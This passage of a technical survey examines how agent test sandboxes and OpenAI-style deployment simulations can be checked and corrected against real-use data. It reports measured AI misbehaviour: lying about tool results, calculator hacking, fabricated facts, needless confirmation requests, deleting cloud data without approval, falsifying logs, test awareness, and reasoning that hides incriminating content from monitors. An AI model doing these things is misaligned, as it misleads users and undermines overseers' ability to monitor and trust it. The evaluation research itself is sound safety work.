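The program splits on the condition with the largest gain and stops when no condition's gain exceeds a set minimum. It uses each variable only once along a branch, so a tree that has split refunds at 500 can't split the larger ones again at 5,000.

The refund service shows what this criterion can miss. Suppose the careless agent, which resends a refund after a timeout, handles one refund of 20 and one of 800 in deployment, and ends each task with a "finish" call. The log contains five snapshots:

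| Amount | Last response | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Refund |
| 20 | "ok" | Finish |
| 800 | None | Refund |
| 800 | "timeout" | Refund |
| 800 | "ok" | Finish |

The entropy of the next action is 0.97 bits. Splitting on "the last response was ok" gains all of it, because that condition predicts every next action, while splitting on "the amount is over 500" gains only 0.02 bits. The tree therefore splits once, on the last response, and stops with two abstract states. One state merges new orders with orders that have timed out, because the agent requests a refund in both cases. The other merges orders paid once with orders paid twice, because the agent finishes in both.

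This tree describes the agent perfectly but is useless for checking the safety rule. CEGAR never merges states that differ on the facts in the rule, but a tree grown from next actions merges them whenever the agent treats them alike. This is likely in the cases that matter most, because a careless agent doesn't respond to differences it should notice.

The paper's appendix allows other targets, such as whether a run ends in a violation. With that target, "over 500" separates the five snapshots perfectly and becomes the first split. But the program can find this split only from a log in which the harm has already occurred.

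#### From counts to probability bounds

The program builds a Markov decision process on the leaves of the tree. If n(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in abstract state s, and n(s, a, t) the number of times this led to state t, then

P(s, a, t) = n(s, a, t) / n(s, a).

Unlike in ProbGuard, the model omits any transition that never occurred. The model checker Storm then computes bounds such as the highest possible probability of success and the lowest possible probability of failure. Both are best cases because they assume the best action in every state. A safety claim needs the highest possible probability of failure, which Storm can also compute.

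TriCEGAR uses the same probabilities to detect unusual runs. It adds up the logarithms of a run's transition probabilities and flags the run if the total is far below the average for earlier runs. To allow for runs of different lengths, it can make the comparison at fixed points, such as after 10 or 20 steps. Koohestani and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 anomalous traces, generated from randomized file operations, and it produced many false positives. Some false positives are unavoidable with this kind of rule. For example, a threshold that cuts off the lowest 5% of ordinary scores flags about 50 of 1,000 ordinary traces.

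Each probability in the score is conditional on the action, so the score measures how surprising an action's result was and ignores how rarely the agent chooses that action. An agent that rarely deletes files gets no penalty for deleting one if deletion has always had the same result. This is a weakness in a monitor of agents, but it could be useful for sandboxes, because detecting deployment discrepancies requires measuring surprising results. In a model learned from the two-state refund sandbox, a first refund always leads to "ok", so a timeout in deployment would have a probability of zero and stand out immediately, provided that the tree distinguishes the two responses.

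#### The refinement loop that is still missing

Despite its name, TriCEGAR does not yet refine anything from counterexamples. The appendix specifies a refinement loop, but Koohestani and colleagues list its implementation as ongoing work, and the paper's submission history shows only one version, from January 2026. The working parts are the trace capture, the tree, the decision process, the model checking and the anomaly score.

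In the planned loop, a model checker tests a rule on the abstract model. If the rule fails, the program looks for the failing path in the log. If it finds a matching trace, or a plausible extension of one, it reports a real failure. Otherwise it calls the path spurious and splits the abstract states responsible, again by information gain. The loop ends when the rule holds or a real failure turns up. It can also end without an answer, if no split gains enough information or the program reaches a limit on the size of the tree or the number of rounds.

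TriCEGAR makes an important change to how the original CEGAR loop tests whether a path is spurious. The original replays the path on the concrete system, which shows whether it can happen. TriCEGAR would instead look the path up in a log, which shows only whether it has happened. Even an error-free deployment log contains only some of the traces that can occur. TriCEGAR would treat any failing path missing from the log as spurious, even one that can occur, unless it accepted the path as a plausible extension. It would then refine the model until such paths disappeared.

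This assumption is wrong for correcting a sandbox, because the behaviour that matters is what the evaluation left out. Sandbox logs can't contain conditions that the sandbox lacks, and deployment logs omit anything the deployed agents never triggered.

A model built from a log can miss a problem that a crude model built from the sandbox's program would catch. CEGAR's first abstract model of the refund sandbox raised an alarm about double payments, which can occur in the real service. No sandbox trace contains an order with two payments, so a model learned from those traces would not include that state and would raise no alarm.

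Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract model may miss behaviour nobody has observed. They write that if a rule holds in the model, all observed traces satisfy it. For a rule such as "never pay twice", this guarantee adds little, since someone could check the logged traces directly. The model is more useful for estimating probabilities and suggesting combinations of steps that the log does not contain. The planned loop would mostly discard those combinations, but it would be better to run them on the real service or a faithful copy, as an automata learner does with its membership queries.

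A working refinement loop for probabilistic systems exists outside the field of language models. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, extends the earlier method for small neural networks to rules about probabilities. Its abstraction over-approximates what the network can do in its state space, which requires a description of the environment, not just a record of past runs.

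### ATLAS: categories from a language model

TriCEGAR needs variables with definite values, but much of what an agent receives is free text. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to sort this text into categories. The language model proposes categories for the actions and responses in all the traces, merges those that mean the same thing, and then assigns each step an action category and a response category. Nobody has to define states or predicates by hand. Alergia, an automata-learning algorithm that merges states with similar futures, then builds a Markov chain from the relabelled traces.

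The case study used an agent that tests computer security. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues ran it 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, with at most 20 turns per run, and learned a separate chain for each machine. The agent used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter language model that also did the sorting.

They then tested whether the chains could help much smaller models with the same tasks. Each small model made five attempts on each machine, or 60 in all:

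| Help given to the small model | Successes, 8 billion parameters | Successes, 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Most common successful path | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Short plan written in advance | 5 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Detailed plan written in advance | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| One suggestion at a time, following the chain | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

In the last row, a program tracked the small model's position in the chain and suggested one next action after each step. With this help, the larger of the two models succeeded at least once on 6 of the 12 machines. The chains evidently contain usable information about the tasks, and tracking the current state helps small models that lose their place in a long plan.

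However, the experiment doesn't show that the chains are accurate. The hints drew on actual commands from the earlier runs, and no comparison group received those commands without a learned chain. The small models also worked on the same machines the chains were learned from, so the experiment tested transfer between models rather than prediction of a new environment.

The data for estimating probabilities were also sparse. One of the chains has 57 states, but 20 runs of at most 20 turns contain at most 400 steps, or about seven per state. If Alergia's strictness parameter α is 0.05, as in the earlier refund example, it can't separate two states with the same label and seven observations each, because their frequencies would have to differ by 103 percentage points. At this sample size, the distinctions between rarely visited states must come almost entirely from the language model's labels.

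Errors in those labels would be hard to correct. If a language model put "timeout" and "refused" into one "error" category, the learner would receive the same label for a pending order and a settled one. The method of Howar and colleagues could split such a category after a counterexample, but ATLAS has no equivalent step. Adding one seems feasible, since ATLAS keeps the original traces and could sort them again.

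ATLAS models the agent's strategy together with the responses it received. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues note that a version of Alergia for Markov decision processes could give an environment-centred view instead. They also mention PreAct, which builds state machines of the environment, but to make agents faster at repeated tasks.

### How well language models use counterexamples

A language model could also take the learner's place and revise the environment model. Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* using regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. Each pattern in their tests corresponds to a finite state machine, so the task resembles learning a small environment model. In each round, a language model proposed a pattern, and a program compared it with the correct one and returned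 strings that only one of the two matched.

The hardest patterns contained repetitions nested several levels deep. In a basic syntax, gpt-oss-120b found 3.2% of these when it received only random examples. It found 23.8% with counterexamples, and 38.1% when it also had to review its previous mistake and repair any answer that contradicted the known examples. In a richer syntax, the full procedure raised its success rate on the hardest patterns from 38.9% to 74.1%. A different model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, found 85.7% of the hardest patterns in the basic syntax.

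L* could improve on these results on the same problems. The correct machines had only three to nine states, and L* would find every one if it could make membership queries as well as receive counterexamples. A language model's advantage is that it can edit a sandbox's program directly, whereas L* produces a state machine that somebody must still build into the sandbox.

Some runs used individual strings as counterexamples, and others used clusters that each describe many similar strings, such as a fixed text with any digit in one position. On patterns with two levels of nested repetition in the basic syntax, using clusters instead of individual strings raised success from 47.6% to 85.7%. A model repairing a sandbox might likewise learn more from "refunds between 501 and 5,000 time out" than from one trace with a refund of 800. But Liu and colleagues could compute the clusters because their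 program had access to the correct pattern. For a real service, engineers would have to find the range through further queries.

### VeriEvolve: refining the grader

*VeriEvolve* (Li, Yuksel and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to carry out a complete refinement loop, but it refines the grader, the program that decides whether an agent has completed a task, rather than the environment. The main experiment used 30 file and folder tasks from MCPMark, a benchmark with its own expert-written checks. A language model with no access to those checks used each task's instructions to produce examples of correct and incorrect final states and wrote a grader to tell them apart.

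The graders agreed with the expert checks on all 141 of these examples, and on 113 of 122 different final states that agents later produced. In the other nine cases, the graders wrongly accepted three states and wrongly rejected six. The perfect score on the examples was somewhat misleading because the same process had produced both the examples and the graders.

The graders were still good enough to guide improvements to the agents. Li and colleagues kept each grader fixed while a language model revised the agents' prompts and working methods to raise their grades. According to the expert checks, a weaker agent based on GLM-5.2 went from completing 6 tasks to 18, and a Claude agent went from 27 to all 30. The study did not compare this method with simply giving the agents the same number of attempts, so repeated tries may account for part of the gain.

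VeriEvolve then used the three wrongly accepted states as counterexamples. In one task, the agent had to copy a folder structure and put a placeholder in each empty folder. The grader checked only five of the eight empty folders, so it accepted a copy without the other three. VeriEvolve compared this copy with one by the stronger agent and turned their differences into pairs of test cases, each with one case that had the defect and one that didn't. A language model then made a three-line change to the grader so that it also checked the missing folders. Before accepting the change, VeriEvolve checked that the revised grader accepted the stronger agent's copy, rejected the faulty one and gave the same verdicts on all earlier cases.

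This procedure repaired all three graders. Writing the new test cases and revising the graders took about 64,000 tokens, less than 1% of the total for this stage. Nearly all the rest went to rerunning the weaker agent, which then solved one of the three tasks.

However, the loop could start only because the expert checks had found the three mistakes. Li and colleagues later examined whether disagreement between the two agents' final states could replace those checks. Disagreement would have caught all three mistakes, but it would also have wrongly flagged 10 of the 18 correct states.

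The same steps could work for a sandbox, where errors may be easier to find. A deployment trace records how the real service responded, so a program can compare that response directly with the sandbox's prediction. The trace does not record whether the agent's final result deserved to pass. The regression check would also be valuable, because changing the sandbox to reproduce one new trace can easily make its predictions wrong for older ones.

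### From deployment back to the sandbox

None of these systems has closed the loop from deployment back to a sandbox. They differ in what they model and in what could show that the model is wrong:

| System | What it models | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentGuard | The agent's progress through its task | New traces change the probabilities, but not the states |
| ProbGuard | The agent and its surroundings together | Nothing during deployment |
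| TriCEGAR | The agent's behaviour, including the results of its actions | The log, in a loop not yet implemented |
| ATLAS | The agent's strategy, including the responses it receives | More traces, if someone runs the learner again |
| VeriEvolve | The grader | Expert checks that identify its mistakes |

*Beyond Component Testing*, a review from July 2026, found the same gap more widely. Most work on monitoring provides local safeguards for an agent, and the review found no full system that connects requirements, simulation and evidence from operation. Tools that generate sandboxes also lack this connection. *ClawEnvKit* (2026), for example, automatically generates environments so that developers can test every change to an agent before release, but it treats monitoring of real use as a separate layer.

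*Testing Agentic Service Systems* (October 2026) gives the most explicit plan for joining the two. It proposes an "Agentic Living Lab", a versioned test environment that engineers correct when real operation contradicts it. In a factory, the agent would run in "shadow mode", receiving live data from the production system while all its consequential actions remained simulated. This could reveal conditions that the lab lacks, such as temporary maintenance, shift changes or staff overriding a schedule. Engineers would then have to decide whether the agent had failed under a correctly modelled constraint, the lab had misrepresented the constraint, or the evidence was too ambiguous to tell. Later agents would face the corrected lab. The paper leaves all of this to a later study.

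Shadow mode would find only some of the discrepancies. It exposes the agent to real events but never carries out the agent's actions, so it can't reveal how the real system would respond to them. A refund agent in shadow mode would receive real orders and balances, but its refund requests would still go to the simulated service, which never times out.

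## How well do simulations rebuilt from deployment data predict behaviour?

Deployment simulation, which OpenAI uses before releasing a model, replays recorded events rather than the live ones an agent faces in shadow mode. Testers take real conversations with an older model and have an unreleased model write the next response. The test can therefore include conditions the testers never thought of, as long as these occurred in earlier use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the models did after release.

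### From an old conversation to a forecast

1. Sample recent conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and remove identifying information.
2. Delete the older model's last response. The rest of the conversation is the prefix.
3. Have the new model respond to the same prefix. A response can include many tool calls before the final text.
4. Have other language models grade the responses. They count known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones.
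5. Turn the counts into forecasts, and freeze them before anyone looks at the results from real use.
6. After the release, grade a sample of real conversations in the same way and compare.

If K of N simulated responses show a misbehaviour, the forecast rate is (K + ½)/(N + 1). The added half keeps the forecast above zero, so a behaviour that never appears in 100,000 responses gets a forecast of about 0.5 per 100,000.

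Suppose a customer of the invented refund service asked for a refund of 800, the older agent's request timed out, and the customer then wrote "please try again". The timeout is in the prefix, so the new model has to deal with it even if the company's sandbox never times out. But if the new model resends the refund request, the simulation needs a response from the service, which the log may not contain.

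The main study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine covered misalignment, such as lying about what a tool returned, or awareness of being tested.

OpenAI made predictions only for GPT-5.4 and simulated the earlier releases in retrospect. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before any team member had looked at the real rates used to check them.

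### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

OpenAI compared the simulation with two simpler forecasting methods. One used its existing test of deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation and this test each predicted whether the rates of nine categories of harmful content would rise or fall at each of the three model changes, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Across all 27 cases, the simulation was correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

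The gap between 92% and 54% overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the six errors from the difficult prompts concerned extremism, where no model had given an unsafe response to any of the prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, and OpenAI counted that as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the difficult prompts score 7. Only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts made in advance. The simulation got all four right, and the difficult prompts got two.

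The other comparison was with simply assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. OpenAI's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would do better than this across all 20 categories. It did not (p = 0.66 in the final analysis). Some of the individual results, per 100,000 responses, show why:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
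|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation did better in 11 categories and worse in 9, but the average depends mostly on the common behaviours. OpenAI scored each forecast p against the real rate q with

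−[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)],

where lower is better. For rare behaviours, a forecast of c times the real rate scores worse than a perfect one by about q(c − 1 − ln c). The same relative error therefore costs ten times as much for a behaviour that is ten times as common. Fabricated facts were about nine times as common as calculator hacking, so underestimating them 2.5-fold cost more than underestimating calculator hacking 21-fold.

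A single number could therefore change the overall result. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. With this mistake, the simulation did slightly better on average than the old rates, though not significantly, and after the correction it did slightly worse.

A simulation can reveal a behaviour and still be badly wrong about how common it is. One example is calculator hacking, in which a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while presenting the result as a search. It first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only new kind of misalignment that OpenAI found in the ChatGPT conversations it studied. An automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a rate far below GPT-5.2's, but the rate tripled.

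The old rates are hard to improve on as predictions because most rates change little. In the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between consecutive releases. A simulation is more useful when a rate changes a lot, and OpenAI emphasises that its simulation estimated rates better than both alternatives in categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold. But nobody knows in advance which categories these will be, and choosing them afterwards guarantees that the old rate is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5.

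### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulation is unrealistic or because people use the new model differently. OpenAI separated these causes by running a further simulation after the release. Let r be the new model's real rate, f the forecast made from the old model's conversations, and s the rate when the new model is simulated on conversations from its own deployment. Then

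f/r = (f/s) × (s/r).

The ratio f/s reflects the change in conversations, because f and s share the same model and simulation. The ratio s/r measures the simulation's fidelity, because s and r share the same model and kind of conversation, and differ only in that s comes from simulation and r from real use.

The two errors can partly cancel, so checking only the final forecast can hide both. Suppose the real rate is 40 per 100,000, the simulation on new conversations gives 20, and the forecast was 30. The forecast is only 25% too low, but the simulation misses half of the misbehaviour, and the old conversations elicited 50% more of it than the new ones.

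OpenAI found that poor fidelity caused much of the error, especially in the worst forecasts. The team suspects the main reason was that the simulation ran the models through different software from that used to serve real users, a difference OpenAI has since corrected. Using the most recent conversations may also reduce the error from changes in traffic.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to refine a test environment, because testers can improve a simulation but can't control how people will use a new model. But the finding comes from four consecutive models in one series, and it might not hold after a larger change in what agents can do.

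Testers can also measure fidelity before a release by simulating the model already in use on its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, does this with GPT-5.5. For harmful content, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and the errors were mostly consistent with chance. For misalignment, the median was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large for chance to explain. The corrected simulation still had faults, but OpenAI could tell which categories they affected.

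### The tool simulator as a case of refinement

Agents that use tools are the hardest to simulate faithfully. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files and outside services. OpenAI doesn't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so another language model, the tool simulator, writes the tool results. OpenAI tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work. In the test, GPT-5.5 redid the last response in each task, and GPT-5.4 simulated the tools.

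A language model with nothing but the conversation to go on has to invent file contents and error messages. OpenAI therefore gave it four resources:

| Resource | What it provides | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The original run | Recorded responses to the same or similar calls, including temporary failures | Helps less when the new model takes a different path |
| The code as it was at the time, in an isolated container | Actual results of running a command | Covers only commands that need no network or outside data |
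| A database of calls and responses from other conversations | Examples of what each tool usually returns | The examples come from other situations |
| Read-only access to network services | What a request would probably have returned | Can't carry out changes |

The tool simulator's sources correspond closely to those an automata learner could query: stored logs, a copy of the system, and the live system for harmless requests. When none of these provides the answer, the learner leaves the cell in its table empty until somebody runs the query, while the simulator guesses.

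The original run matters for safety because it preserves faults. According to OpenAI's team, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulation without them would probably underestimate misbehaviour. Replaying real faults also means evaluators don't have to decide how often to inject them.

To measure realism, OpenAI gave a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the shared prefix with a real and a simulated version of the final response, and asked it to pick the real one. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately rewrote the simulator's instructions to fool the judge and the judge's instructions to catch the simulator. The judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6% of pairs without the four resources and in 49.5% with all four. Each resource the team tested separately also helped.

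The alternation resembles a refinement loop in which each simulated run that the judge detects serves as a counterexample. But the verdict applies to a whole run and doesn't identify which tool response was wrong. The judge is also a language model without access to the real service, so it can only assess whether a run looks wrong, whereas CEGAR and automata learning use the concrete system to determine what counts as an error.

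### What a score near 50% means

Suppose the judge recognises the simulated run in a fraction d of pairs and guesses in the rest. The simulated run then passes for the real one in a fraction

w = (1 − d)/2

of pairs. A score of 11.6% means that the judge recognised about 77% of the simulations, and a score of 49.5% means that it recognised about 1%. If the judge is also systematically misled in some pairs, it could recognise more than this and still score about the same.

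A better judge might recognise more simulations. OpenAI reports a score of 42% in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol judged simulations of itself. In September, the same judge gave 42.6% for simulations of a newer model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). By the formula, it recognised about 15% of them. The agents and tasks had also changed, so the lower scores don't prove that the original judge was too weak, but they do show that the method won't always score 49.5%.

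A plausible response can also be wrong. After a large refund has timed out, a tool simulator might answer a second request with "refused: refund already in progress". Many payment services would do this, but the invented refund service pays again. A judge who doesn't know the service has no reason to object, so the careless agent passes the test.

Rare errors also barely affect the score. If the simulator leaves out a condition that matters in one run out of 1,000, even a judge who always noticed the omission would lower the score by only 0.05 percentage points. OpenAI needs realism on average to estimate the rates of fairly common behaviours, but that is much less useful for finding out whether an unusual fault leads to a double payment.

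Comparing rates of misbehaviour is therefore a more relevant test than asking a judge. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own coding tasks, most kinds of misalignment occurred about as often as in the real runs, with differences just about within the margins of error. This suggests that the remaining differences between simulated and real tools did not greatly change how often the agent misbehaved, at least on these tasks. The tasks came from the part of the traffic for which OpenAI had the complete code, so tasks that depend mainly on outside services may be harder to simulate.

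### Whether models notice the simulation

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. OpenAI measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. Another copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it came from real use or a test. A monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. A second monitor looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the task's scenario. For example, a model is metagaming if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying, even if it doesn't think it is being tested.

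| Measure | Conventional tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation classified as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

For simulated deployment, the first figure was 5.1%, and all three were within a factor of 2.6 of the figures for real use. This is a large improvement, but some of it follows directly from the design, because nearly everything in a simulated conversation is real except the last response. GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise conventional tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py".

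Two of the measures count only what a model writes in its reasoning. In a test that tempted o3 to falsify a log, OpenAI found metagaming in 54.9% of runs late in o3's capability training and 2.7% of runs with the deployed version. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

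The results are less reassuring for a newer coding agent. When OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on internal Codex tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so OpenAI considers the 42.6% score from the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, more informative. That seems questionable, because the score measures how well Sol can recognise a simulation rather than what Astra believes while working. Metagaming, however, was almost equally common in simulated and real use. Measuring test awareness in Astra's own real traffic after release would be a better comparison.

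Simulated tools can also reveal to a model that it is being tested. In the same system card, the UK's AI Security Institute describes security tests in which language models simulated every tool. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. The institute could not yet tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

### Public conversations instead of private ones

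Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their conversations published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared how often the new responses fell into each of 19 categories with the rates in real use.

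About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is rough but still informative, because the most common behaviours were thousands of times more frequent than the rarest. In a narrower comparison, OpenAI reported an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Old prefixes can also reveal a new model's faults. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the WildChat simulations at about the rate seen in real use, although the original conversations could not have contained it.

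When predicting behaviour from WildChat, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger in six categories related to agents' work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than in the other categories. This is consistent with WildChat's content, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and few resembled a long task with tools. A public collection of agents' traces would be more useful for improving sandboxes, but it would need the same validation against private data.

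Outside evaluators also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error for misalignment rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse. This makes sense because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model's reasoning showed uncertainty.

Public data also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to identify any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misalignment in invented scenarios. For these models, the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Ordinary conversations may therefore contain signs of more serious problems. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a more mundane explanation,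 that both rankings mostly reflect general quality, such as following instructions and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.4 may also favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

### Later forecasts and other developers

A forecast tests a simulation only if someone can check it later. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI made forecasts from GPT-5.4 conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that by July it had changed the simulation too much to compare those forecasts fairly with the real rates. Any improvement to a simulation can make earlier forecasts unusable for judging its accuracy. Running the old and new versions side by side for one release would preserve the comparison, though it would take more resources.

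OpenAI made a more accurate forecast when it simulated GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding work. It predicted that the model would more often take actions that users would neither expect nor accept, such as deleting cloud data without approval. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed increases close to those predicted. This is probably the best evidence so far that the method works for agents, although some of the prefixes came from employees' use of an early version of the same model.

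OpenAI simulated 54,218 tasks for GPT-6 Astra and found 34 such actions, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor judged the models by their reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. Missed misbehaviour probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, because harmful outcomes also fell, from 18.8% to 3.4%, in separate tests with workplace applications.

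All of these accuracy figures come from OpenAI, which owns the data and the models. In November, the research organisation Transluce announced plans for a six-week independent review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Transluce will have staff on site at OpenAI.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how Nubank, a digital bank, uses simulations for a related purpose, to test customer-service agents before they reach customers. The agents have the same tool definitions as in real use, but the tools are simulated. They return invented data in the correct format and keep track of changes. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls.

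Nubank uses its simulation to decide which versions to test live, and doesn't expect it to reproduce real use exactly. Most of the engineering work went into connecting the simulation to the bank's systems, and the tool definitions, examples, logins and simulated customers needed continual updating. Replaying real conversations would remove some of this work, but engineers would still need to keep the simulated tools consistent with the real ones.

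### Using traces without building a model

Deployment simulation uses the trace itself, whereas automata learning turns it into a state or transition that remains in the model. This avoids one of the main difficulties of the formal methods, because nobody has to choose categories in advance. A refund keeps its exact amount, such as 800, and the customer's exact words stay in the prefix. The test can also include rare combinations of circumstances even if nobody understands them.

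The prefixes also avoid one kind of false alarm, because the real environment produced every response in them. However, an older model chose the earlier actions, so the new model might never have reached the same situation. After the prefix, the tool simulator can introduce false alarms and omissions.

A correction to a deployment simulation lasts only while the sampled data includes the behaviour it is based on. Pending orders disappear from the simulation if the next sample of conversations contains none, whereas L* keeps the refund service's pending state once it has found it. The simulation also has no explicit model that a computer could search for a double payment, so a clean result covers only the sampled prefixes and the responses that the new model happened to give.

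Repeated corrections are also not guaranteed to converge. When the automata-learning algorithm L* models a service, the service's number of states limits how many counterexamples the algorithm can need, but a deployment simulation has no comparable limit. The simulation's error can fall after one correction and rise when the next model is tested, and a judge's score can fall simply because the judge has improved.

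The two approaches could be combined by giving the tool simulator a learned state machine of the refund service as a fifth resource. When an agent resends a large refund after a timeout, the state machine would supply the answer "ok" and a balance of 2, and the language model would only have to format them as the real service does. When the service changes, the sampled conversations would supply traces that contradict the state machine. Engineers would need state machines only for the few services where a wrong guess could hide serious harm.

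## How likely is a sampled check to miss an omitted condition?

Deployment simulation and the random tests used in place of equivalence queries both examine a sample of what can happen. If a rare condition never appears in the sample, the check passes whether or not the sandbox handles that condition correctly. When the runs are independent, the probability of missing the condition is easy to calculate.

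### The miss probability

Suppose a condition, such as a refund that completes after its timeout, appears in a fraction r of all runs. A single run misses it with probability 1 − r. For independent runs these probabilities multiply, so N runs all miss it with probability

(1 − r)^N.

For small r, this is close to e^(−rN). If the condition appears in one run in 1,000, then 100 runs miss it 90% of the time, 1,000 runs 37%, and 3,000 runs 5%. It takes about 3/r runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a condition at least once.

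*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 30 million conversations. OpenAI accounted for this limit in its registered hypotheses. One of them was that ChatGPT traffic would contain no new kind of misalignment at a rate of about 0.003% or more, roughly the lowest rate at which a problem has a 95% chance of appearing in 100,000 responses.

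The rule also gives an upper limit on the rate of a condition that a check never found. After a million clean runs, that limit is 3 in a million (with 95% confidence), or 300 occurrences in 100 million conversations. This assumes that the checker recognises the condition whenever it appears. If an automated audit notices only half of the cases, the check needs twice as many runs to give the same limit.

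A sandbox probably lacks many rare conditions. The expected number that N runs miss is the sum of (1 − r)^N over those conditions, where r is the fraction of runs in which a condition appears. If there are 1,000 conditions that each appear in one run in a million, a million runs would miss about 368 of them. Each of these is negligible alone, but together they would appear about 368 times in the next million runs.

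### When the runs are not independent

Suppose a payment provider has an outage on 1% of days, and 10% of refunds time out on those days, so one refund in 1,000 times out overall. If testers send 3,000 refunds on 3,000 randomly chosen days, they have a 95% chance of seeing a timeout. If they send all 3,000 on one random day, they have a 99% chance of seeing none, so the number of days matters more here than the number of refunds.

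Repeated tests can be even less informative. In a sandbox like *MultiVerse*, where the same calls always return the same results, if an agent also takes the same steps each time, a thousand runs provide no more information than one.

The formula has a version for dependent runs. Let rᵢ be the probability that run i shows the condition, given that none of the earlier runs did. The probability that all N runs miss it is then exactly

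(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_N).

On a day without an outage, every rᵢ after the first few is close to zero, because each successful refund makes an outage less likely. But nobody can work out these conditional probabilities from the overall rate of timeouts without also knowing what causes them, and people don't know the cause when it is a condition they have never seen.

### A simulator without a wall

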